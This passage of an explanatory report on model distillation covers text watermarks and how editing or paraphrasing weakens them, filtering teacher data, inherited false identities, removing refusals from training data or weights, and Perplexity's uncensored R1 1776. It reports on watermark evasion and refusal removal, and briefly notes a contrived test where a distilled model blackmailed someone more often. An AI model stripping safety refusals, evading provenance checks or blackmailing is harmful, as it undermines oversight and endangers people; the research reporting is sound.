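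Light editing is less effective at removing a watermark. If the watermark depends on the two preceding tokens, the evidence at a given position survives only if that token and the two before it stay the same. Changing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves the evidence intact at 42% of positions, or 24% if the watermark depends on four preceding tokens.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own watermark. The detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. A test of a student model can compensate for such editing by scoring more text. If editing cut the student's lean toward the watermark to 42% of its former size, the test would need nearly six times as many tokens to reach the same z-score.

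Later training on other text weakens the mark without necessarily removing it. When Sander's team took a student trained on 10% marked data and fine-tuned it again on text written by people, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. A distiller determined to remove the mark has better methods, and Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) note in *Watermarking* that no watermark can withstand every attacker who adapts to it. Watermarks are therefore more likely to expose a developer who used marked text carelessly or unknowingly than one who tried to hide having done so.

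### Text quality and marks designed for distillation

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but can make the text worse. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification*. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it cut correctness by three percentage points in one model and had no measurable effect in the other, but the detector did little better than chance.

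The weak watermark signal in code matters because, according to Anthropic, distillers mostly want to copy a model's coding, reasoning and tool use. A test can pool many programs written by the student model, which may partly make up for the weak signal in each. If SynthID's key never changes, repeated answers to one prompt can become more alike, although each looks normal by itself.

Some researchers design watermarks to survive distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) observes that a student inherits only a diluted version of an ordinary watermark. The teacher's owner doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so the method uses a substitute student to choose how to alter the teacher's probabilities. The owner then tests whether the real student's text is independent of the watermark's key. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection*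 (2025) derives separate tests for students that inherit a watermark fully and those that inherit it in part.

Developers can use a related method to recognise copies of their own models. They train a watermark into the model's weights that appears in its answers to one kind of request, such as requests in French. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) reports that weakening the watermark improves the model's text but makes the mark harder to detect, and that more advanced watermarks help only a little. Ordinary watermarks have to be detectable in one short passage, which limits how sparse they can be. A mark meant to identify a model could be sparser, because the owner can collect as many answers as the test needs.

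### Which deployed models watermark their text

Google has watermarked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), its researchers describe this as probably the first large-scale use of a text watermark. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no text watermark at Anthropic, and OpenAI had developed one but not released it.

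The European Union's AI Act changed this by requiring providers to mark AI-generated content. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market, according to the law firm Bristows. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 watermarked models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, including to text from the API. In six of the older models, it may be unreliable if the user changes the sampling settings, as someone collecting training data might.

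OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI would roll it out first to users in the European Union. API customers could choose whether to turn it on, so a distiller using the API could leave it off.

Outsiders can't easily confirm Anthropic's statements about which models are watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) had Claude models write a 40-digit number after a short phrase and then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the number's last digit should shift the choice in the same direction whatever phrase came first. In September, the average share of answers naming the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. It varied by 12 points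 in Sonnet 5 and 7 in Haiku 4.5, which were not yet on Anthropic's list of watermarked models.

By November Anthropic had listed both models as watermarked. Sonnet 5's variation had risen to 47 points, with a pattern closely matching Fable's, which suggests that the test had detected a watermark in Sonnet. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. However, an unwatermarked Qwen model varied by 59 points in a similar test, so the size of the effect alone is weak evidence of a watermark. Desyatirikov concludes that only Anthropic's own detector can establish whether Fable's answers are watermarked.

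### Compared with evidence from style

A watermark protects much better against false accusations than naturally occurring style does. Nobody knows in advance how alike two unrelated models will be, so a test based on resemblance has to set its threshold using other models, as Rawat's did. A watermark test has a known baseline because the secret key picks the favoured words at random. With a p-value threshold of 10⁻⁵, an investigator who tested 100 innocent models would expect 0.001 false alarms. In Sander's experiment, students trained only on the teacher's unmarked text showed no sign of the watermark.

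Paraphrasing largely erases an inherited watermark, but Sun's style classifier could still identify the source of most paraphrased answers. An investigator might therefore detect a teacher's style in a student model even when no trace of the teacher's watermark remains.

A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how the marked text reached the student, which may have picked it up from web pages. A separate key for each customer could link a student to particular accounts, but Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a person or organisation. *DITTO* shows that someone can also forge a watermark in other text by using a student that has inherited it. A third model trained on that text might then appear to have learned from the original teacher.

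The company that holds the watermark key is usually also the one making the accusation, so an independent auditor with access to the key could produce a more credible result than the company's own claim. Anthropic offers its detector to selected organisations, including regulators and independent researchers, but a full test of a student model also requires marked text from the teacher and a way to score hundreds of thousands of tokens.

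A watermark can help only if the teacher's text was already marked when the student's developer collected it. The dated exchanges in Anthropic's September report and the release of Kimi K3 all came before Anthropic introduced its watermark. The watermark therefore can't confirm or refute the report's allegations, or show whether K3 learned from Claude before its release.

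## Filtering and rewriting synthetic data before training

Developers usually delete some of a teacher model's answers before training a student on the rest, and they may have another model rewrite some of those they keep. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe in detail how the Allen Institute for AI cleaned the data for the models of the same names.

Both pipelines start by excluding whole sources. The institute left out ShareGPT because its users had not agreed to let anyone train models on their conversations. For Tülu 3, it instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, another collection of real chats. Those conversations were with GPT-4, so Tülu 3 still learned from an OpenAI model.

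### Names of models and companies

Developers use keyword filters to remove identity claims. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI deleted examples containing words such as "OpenAI", along with answers that gave information about models or their developers. For OLMo 3, it also searched users' prompts and removed mentions of cutoff dates, which could lead the student model to describe itself wrongly. These filters removed about 4% of one batch of WildChat conversations and almost none of a set of 1.2 million reasoning examples.

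Even an accurate filter misses some names. Suppose 20,000 of a million answers name another developer. A filter that catches 95% of them deletes 19,000 and leaves 1,000. That is only 0.1% of the remaining data, but most of the rest has nothing to do with the student's identity. When a user asks who made the student, the examples that answer that question matter most.

To counter false identity claims that survive filtering, developers commonly add examples that state the model's identity correctly. Tülu 3's data includes 24 prompts with hand-written answers, each repeated ten times, for a total of 240 examples. If 100 false claims such as "I was made by OpenAI" survive filtering and the developer adds 240 correct answers, 29% of the identity answers in the training data will still be wrong.

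The surviving names may also cluster where the filter is weakest. A list of English keywords misses names written in Chinese characters, so a student could learn its own name in English and another model's in Chinese. A second filter that caught 95% of the remaining names would cut the 1,000 to 50, but it would have to use different criteria, since running the same keywords again would remove nothing.

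### Replacing the teacher's name

A developer could instead keep these examples and replace "Claude" with the student's own name. That would correct "I'm Claude", but the same answer might also mention Anthropic, a version number or a usage policy. For example, Grok cited "OpenAI's use case policy", a phrase that replacing "ChatGPT" would not have changed. Replacing every "Claude" also creates errors. A correct statement that Anthropic released Claude becomes false, and the painter Claude Monet's first name is changed.

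Even replacing every mention of the teacher's name leaves the teacher's prose in the data, and some of the student models in Zhong's experiments learned to call themselves Claude from answers that never named it. Adding examples with the student's own name probably helps, since post-trained models often resisted this effect. But cleaning the fine-tuning data doesn't change what the base model learned about other assistants in pre-training. *Olmo 3* notes that maintaining a model's identity after heavy distillation takes considerable work on the data and the system prompt.

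### Refusals

In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford describes trying to remove a teacher's refusals from training data. Hartford started with the data for WizardLM, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to 70,000 instructions. To filter it, Hartford adapted a script that others had written to remove refusals from the data for Vicuna, a model trained on ShareGPT conversations. Hartford then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the remaining examples in the same way as the original WizardLM. Hartford also released an uncensored version of Wizard-Vicuna, and says the process is the same for any such model.

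According to Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, Hartford removed 15,026 rows, or 21%, from the WizardLM data, leaving 54,974. The filtering script targeted moralising and biased answers as well as outright refusals. Some of the original refusals served little purpose. In one, ChatGPT declined to help with a word puzzle about a spy, saying it couldn't assist with espionage.

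Hartford describes the retrained model as much more compliant, but gives only one example, a request for insults, and no refusal rates. A later model card, *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, cautions that no such model is truly uncensored because LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs". This fits the earlier finding that LLaMA 1 7B, the base model for Hartford's first version, already refused about half of harmful requests. Filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove refusals that the model learned before fine-tuning.

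Filters that look for refusal phrases miss most political censorship of the kind found in DeepSeek-R1, which usually gave slanted answers instead of refusing. A developer who wants to remove this censorship would do better to search for politically sensitive subjects and read or replace the answers.

Deleting every refusal also removes useful protections. The Allen Institute kept about 111,000 examples on safety and on when to decline a request, 12% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. When it left them out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while every other score changed by less than two points. The examples included harmless requests that resemble ones a model should decline, which helped prevent unnecessary refusals. A developer can therefore delete a teacher's refusals and add a chosen set without losing much general ability.

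### Wrong answers

Checking answers is meant to catch false statements and faulty methods, and it works best where a program can do it. For OLMo 3, the institute checked answers to maths and programming problems. It also checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

Other errors have to be found by people reading the data. People who corrected the Alpaca dataset by hand found that many instructions referred to material on the internet. In an example from the *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, the instruction asked for a 200-word summary of an article but gave only the address of a BBC page. The teacher model couldn't open the page, so it invented a summary. Such examples do more damage than an isolated wrong date because they can teach the student model to make up the contents of other documents it hasn't read.

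Answer checking matters less for mathematical reasoning, where student models can learn a lot from traces that end in a wrong answer. It also can't stop a student from learning to guess, which can happen even if every training answer is true.

A correct response can also contain habits the developer doesn't want. About 0.1% of responses from QwQ, one of OLMo 3's teachers, contained massive repetition, and some repetitive reasoning traces still ended in the right answer. The institute deleted responses that repeated a sentence or paragraph at least ten times, or a phrase at least 50 times. It also deleted responses in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, to keep OLMo 3 writing in English. Neither rule targeted ordinary verbal habits such as saying "wait", which OLMo 3 picked up.

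### Scores from another model

People can't read every answer in a large dataset, so developers often have another model score the answers. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5. It then fine-tuned LLaMA models on the 9,229 examples (about 18%) that scored at least 4.5.

Three people then compared answers from the 13-billion-parameter filtered model with those from a model of the same size trained on the full dataset. By majority vote, they preferred the filtered model's answer on 63 of 160 prompts and the other model's on 33, with 64 ties. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark results for the 7-billion-parameter models were less clear.

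| Test | All 52,002 examples | The 9,229 with the best scores | About 9,000 chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 33.01 | 33.76 | 31.89 |
| Reading (DROP) | 25.87 | 26.03 | 25.88 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 11.69 | 12.20 | 11.59 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 40.86 | 38.78 | 36.93 |

The model trained on the filtered data beat one trained on a random sample on every test, so ChatGPT's scores were useful for choosing examples. But its gains over the model trained on the full dataset were under one point, and in programming the gain was less than one problem out of 164. Its knowledge score was two points lower, even though ChatGPT had selected the examples for accuracy. As with the 2023 imitation models, people's preferences were a poor measure of how much the model knew.

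The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It deleted 82% of all examples but 88% of the programming examples identifiable by keyword, leaving 85 of 718. Chen and colleagues think this explains why the model showed no advantage in programming on one of their test sets. A developer can avoid the problem by setting a quota for each subject.

Scoring can remove human writing as well as a teacher's mistakes. Chen and colleagues applied the same threshold to Dolly, a collection of 15,000 examples written by people, and kept only 2,996. Students trained on this smaller set gave better answers in the paper's evaluation, so the deleted examples may have been weak. But a developer who adds human text to dilute a teacher's style could lose most of that text at this step.

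A scoring model can't reliably remove mistakes it makes itself, and the data it selects reflects its preferences. For OLMo 3, the institute had GPT-4.1 pick the better and worse answers for preference training. In a fifth of these pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The institute found that controlling for length lowered the model's scores at first but let it improve more steadily during reinforcement learning. Researchers can also use selection to change a trait deliberately, as Shimabucoro's team did by choosing the longest or least toxic of several answers.

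### Rewriting the answers

Deleting some answers hardly reduces the teacher's style, because almost every answer has it. Rewriting the answers targets that style and can greatly weaken some inherited traits. For example, Zhong's caveman rewrite made students much less likely to claim to be Claude.

A developer who wants a usable assistant has to rewrite the teacher's answers more lightly, which preserves more of the teacher's traits. A paraphrase usually keeps the teacher's points and their order, so Sun's classifier could still identify the source of most paraphrased answers.

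The rewriter also becomes a teacher. If GPT-4o rewrites Claude's answers, the student may use fewer of Claude's phrases and more of GPT-4o's, and it may start to call itself ChatGPT instead of Claude. Telling the rewriter to imitate a neutral style may not solve this. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, students still tended to claim the name of the model that actually wrote their data.

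Developers can avoid giving the student another model's style by having an earlier version of the student do the rewriting. In Shimabucoro's experiments, models trained on their own answers changed less. But if the rewriter and the student share a base model, the rewriter could pass on unwanted traits through subliminal learning, so this method suits a rewriter whose behaviour the developer has already tested.

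Rewriting is also expensive, because the rewriter has to generate the whole dataset again. With a teacher like DeepSeek-R1, which writes very long reasoning traces, rewriting both the traces and the answers could mean generating about 18 times as much text as rewriting the answers alone. The rewriter may also introduce mistakes, in which case the developer has to repeat the answer checks.

Some pipelines rewrite the questions. For part of OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data, GPT-4.1 rewrote programming problems into a standard format, then wrote the solutions and tests. This makes answers easier to check automatically, but if GPT-4.1 misunderstands a problem, its solution and tests may share the same mistake, so a wrong solution could pass.

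### Several teachers and human text

Mixing data from several teacher models reduces the share that carries any one model's habits, but it reduces factual errors only where the teachers make different mistakes.

One teacher model can dominate a dataset even when the data comes from many sources. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data drew on people, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others. GPT-4o's maths solutions and GPT-4's WildChat answers alone made up about a third of it. Claude's programs made up less than 4%, and No Robots and OpenAssistant, two collections written by people, made up less than 2%.

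OLMo 3's preference data used a wider range of teachers, with answers from more than 20 models by seven developers. But GPT-4.1 judged all the answers in that part of the data, so using more teachers wouldn't weaken any preference it applied throughout.

Reducing a teacher's share of the training data can also lower test scores. When the institute left out WildChat, Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges chat answers, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. This drop may partly be a real loss of quality, since most other scores also fell slightly, but it may also partly result from a GPT judge giving higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4's.

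Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* compares mixing with deletion in one experiment. Gemini models sometimes express doubt that the year is 2026, even when a document carries that date. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data. The model picked up this date confusion from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not from OLMo 3's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written.

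The researchers then identified the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the student's confusion, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with the original ones removed the confusion. This is probably because deletion leaves the student with no examples of how to handle dates, so it generalises from the rest of Gemini's text, while replacement gives it different behaviour to copy. When a developer knows which subject brings out an unwanted trait, replacing the answers on that subject is therefore better than deleting them.

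Random mixing worked less consistently. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers, so halving that share would roughly halve the confusion. But in a contrived test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, blackmail became more common when Gemini's answers were used for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals. Distress after repeated criticism depended little on which teacher wrote the answers. Google DeepMind suspects that it came from something in Gemini's own training prompts, which changing the teacher wouldn't fix.

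### Traits that don't show in the text

All these filters depend on some sign of the trait in individual answers, so they can miss preferences that pass through subliminal learning or phantom transfer. Comparing a whole dataset with unbiased answers from the same teacher can reveal more, but a developer who buys data or downloads it from the web may have no such answers. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's helps with number lists and similarly neutral data, but protects much less with ordinary prose.

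Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

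## Correcting inherited traits in a trained model

Some traits get past every data filter, and others come from a base model whose training data the developer never controlled. The developer then has to correct the trained student, either by training it further, adding instructions to its prompts, blocking unwanted text during generation or altering its internal activity.

### Fixed answers about name and maker

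Developers usually correct a false identity by fine-tuning the model on a small set of questions about its name and maker, with human-written answers. In *Tulu 3*, the 240 such examples make up 0.026% of the fine-tuning data.

Even so few examples can change more than the developer intended. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that Tülu 3 sometimes says its own maker, the Allen Institute for AI, built other companies' models. They traced this error to the identity examples. Tülu 3 seems to have learned that the institute is the answer to any question about who made an AI model. The institute's keyword filter may have contributed, because it removed answers about other models and their developers, which would have shown that the correct answer depends on the model.

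Murray's team reduced a similar error in Tülu 3. About 250 training examples had taught the model to reject false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but it also began denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples reduced the error, as did adding questions with true premises and correct answers. The retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. A developer could similarly balance training examples about a model's own identity by including correct answers about who made Claude or GPT.

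Fine-tuning data for reasoning models needs to include reasoning traces as well as questions and answers. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples with empty reasoning traces weakens a model's reasoning. The study used 1,200 short dialogues for each identity it taught, and each model wrote its own reasoning for them.

### When the language or question changes

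Training a model on fixed answers works best for questions like those in the training set. *Who do LLMs self identify as* tested 190 models in eight languages without a system prompt. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Errors were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Translating the fixed answers should help, but the developer has to test each language separately.

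A correction can also fail when the question is phrased differently. Krishna and Jain got many false claims from models by hiding the question in a story, though newer versions of some models were much less susceptible. The service that runs the model may also affect the error rate. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own API.

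Developers can also train a model to deny that it goes by a particular name. Berczi and Kim, in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, suspect that many developers have done this for ChatGPT. A model trained this way may still claim other names. Kimi K3, for example, showed signs of such training but sometimes called itself Claude.

The survey of 190 models also included leading questions such as "Are you Qwen?", using ten real names and three invented ones. The invented names showed how readily a model says yes to any name. Of the real names, the models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama.

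### System prompts

The easiest way to correct a model's claimed identity is to state its name in the system prompt, which takes effect immediately. Murray and colleagues found that system prompts can also suppress other unwanted habits from training data. But the correction is lost when someone runs the model without the prompt, as people who download its weights often do.

Another prompt can also override it. In Berczi and Kim's tests, each of the six other models accepted the instruction that it was Kimi in all ten runs. These included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even a model with a well-established name will give a false one when told to.

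Hidden prompts make it harder to tell whether a developer has corrected the model itself. A survey of 238 models on OpenRouter found that only 180 had at least one host that added no text to the user's message.

### Blocking phrases during generation

In *Antislop*, Paech and colleagues present two ways to correct a model's style, one that works while the model writes and one that retrains it. Both start from a list of words and phrases that the model uses far more often than people do.

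Simply banning tokens causes too much damage. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. After each new token, the software checks the text for a listed phrase.
2. If it finds one, it returns to the position where the phrase began.
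3. It lowers the probability of the phrase's first token.
4. It discards any candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely candidate's, then draws again.
5. If the same token comes up again, the software lets the phrase stand, which prevents an endless loop.

The reduction in step 3 depends on a strength s between 0 and 1:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Suppose s is 0.2, which divides the probability by 100, and the cutoff in step 4 is a tenth. The model is writing a story and has reached the word "Princess". It gives "Elara" a 60% probability and "Nadia" 10%. "Elara" falls to 0.6%, which is less than a tenth of the 10% for "Nadia", so the software discards it.

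Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries, and "tapestry" is on the list. Its probability falls from 99% to 0.99%, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.05%, so the software discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary writing but still allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase from Gemma-3-12B's stories, and a judge model rated the writing slightly higher than the original. Banning tokens from a list of 8,000 phrases cut the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100. The sampler can also block sentence templates, and it eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" from a small Qwen model's text.

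Its main drawback is speed. Output slowed by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000, so generating the same text on the same hardware would take about 3 times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one. Paech and colleagues consider these worst-case figures, since most users would need a much shorter list.

### Training on single tokens

The second repair, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), makes the change permanent. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token ("Elara") and several acceptable alternatives ("Nadia", "Freya") as a training example. Training then raises the alternatives' scores relative to the rejected token's. The model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

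For an alternative c and a rejected token r, the loss is:

loss = w × log(1 + e^(m − d)), where d = score of c − score of r

The target margin is m, and d is how far an alternative scores above the rejected token. The weight w is (m − d)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The full method takes a weighted average over all the alternatives. With the default margin of 2, an alternative that scores 1 point above the rejected token has a weight of 0.5. Once it is 2 points ahead, and so about 7.4 times as likely, its weight is 0 and it no longer affects training. Two further penalties limit how far the scores can move from their original values, a loose one for the tokens in the example and a strict one for the rest of the vocabulary.

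Paech's team compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Training | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Long-story quality | Lexical diversity | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% |
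| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% |

FTPO removed more of the listed phrases and did much less harm, but its safeguards were essential. In a separate test that continued training far beyond the default margin, writing quality fell to 19.6. FTPO also worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B. That model tended to repeat itself after this kind of training, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and use of the listed phrases fell by only 66%.

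Language models supplied the quality scores, so human readers still need to check the results. The reduction counts only phrases on the list, so it would not detect a new favourite name such as "Nadia". However, the stable diversity scores suggest that the model's vocabulary did not narrow much overall.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

R1 1776 is the best-known attempt to retrain a model to remove political censorship. The search company Perplexity released it in February 2025 as a corrected version of the full DeepSeek-R1. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and the company used these topics to develop a multilingual censorship classifier. The resulting training set had 40,000 prompts in several languages.

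eWeek describes one change. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 gave no financial forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and judge models to look for evasive or sanitised answers. The model card describes it as fully uncensored and reports that it matched R1 in maths and reasoning.

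Outside tests partly support this. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and found no censored answers. They then compared its answers with uncensored answers they had obtained from R1. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 in 62.5%. In one case, GPT-4.1 found that R1 1776 had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

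These results are the preferences of two models from one company rather than verified error rates. But they suggest that R1 already contained much of the relevant information, and that retraining got the model to answer without making it more accurate. Perplexity's training may also have led it to answer confidently on topics it had little information about, as other fine-tuning can.

Rager and colleagues found a more serious weakness in the smaller version, which Perplexity had built from DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student. Their search for censored topics did not reveal censorship in the model at full precision. When they stored its weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, it again refused questions that are sensitive for the Chinese government. Rounding the weights may have undone some of the small changes from retraining. Developers therefore have to test the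 exact version that users will run.

### Changing the model's internal activity

*Refusal Steering* (2025) addresses censorship without retraining the model on new political answers. It adds a steering vector to the model's internal activity to turn off refusals on political topics. The model's knowledge and other training stay unchanged, so it may still give the government's position. This would be a serious limitation for R1, which usually gives slanted answers instead of refusing.

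*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to a slant toward Chinese government positions in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers tested the pattern at 17 strengths and had Claude Opus 4.1 score the answers to 30 neutrally worded questions.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines two other approaches. One fine-tunes censored Chinese models to be honest on unrelated subjects. The other edits the weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusals, then repairs any damage with light fine-tuning. The paper notes that these models refuse political questions in much the same way as harmful requests, so removing this direction could also remove useful protections.

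None of these methods can correct censorship that happens outside the model. Moonshot's API, for example, blocked most of Berczi and Kim's political questions before they reached Kimi. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes such filters from behaviour in the weights, but outsiders can't easily tell the two apart in closed models.

### Whether the trait is gone or only hidden

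Fine-tuning a corrected model further can show whether the correction removed the trait. In Ziqian Zhong's *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the assistant version of the largest Qwen 3.5 model claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of its answers before further fine-tuning, and in 40.3% after training on text Claude wrote that did not mention its name. Alibaba's identity training had apparently hidden the model's link between Claude's name and writing style without erasing it.

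Identity examples in the pre-training data may not prevent this either. Zhong's two Qwen 3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen before any fine-tuning, which suggests that Alibaba had included such examples, but the 9-billion-parameter model's claimed identity was still easy to change.

The repair only has to stop the model from calling itself Claude. It should not erase the model's information about Claude, which the model needs to answer questions on the subject.

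Reasoning traces can expose an identity that the final answer doesn't show. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* quotes a DeepSeek V3 trace containing the line "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." For a closed model, outsiders may have no such evidence. When Kimi K3 stopped claiming to be Claude, outsiders could not tell whether Moonshot had retrained it or only added a prompt or filter.

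An empty reasoning trace can be a warning sign of censorship. In Rager's tests of the uncorrected Llama student, 96% of refusals followed an empty trace, but only 60% of answers with empty traces were refusals. The rest included short, harmless answers and answers that repeated the Chinese government's position.

Training a model for other purposes doesn't reliably remove an inherited habit either. Tülu 3 learned from one maths dataset to write code for a Python tool it couldn't run, and it sometimes invented the tool's output. Murray's team found that this habit survived reinforcement learning on maths problems, but in Kou's experiment reinforcement learning removed the model's inherited use of the word "wait".

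### Repair compared with cleaning the data

If the developer knows which trait to look for, cleaning the data before training usually takes less work than correcting the model afterward. A keyword search needs almost no compute compared with training, and the developer only has to replace the affected answers. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes this approach for GaMS, a Slovene model. When an answer in the training data gave the wrong name, such as Qwen, the developers generated a new answer using a prompt that contained the correct facts about GaMS.

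If a trait is discovered after training, adding corrective examples should take far less compute than retraining on cleaner data. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 64 processors 50 hours, or 3,200 processor-hours, and preference training and reinforcement learning came after that. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the 240 identity answers took less than one processor-hour. Retraining could also change unrelated abilities. Three runs that differed only in their random seed had average test scores between 70.0 and 72.6.

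Repairing censorship can take much more work than preventing it. Perplexity needed 40,000 prompts to retrain DeepSeek's model, which has 671 billion parameters, while in Naseh's experiment ten slanted answers were enough to make a small Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. But Perplexity could not clean DeepSeek's data before the model was trained, nor can anyone else who starts from another company's finished model.
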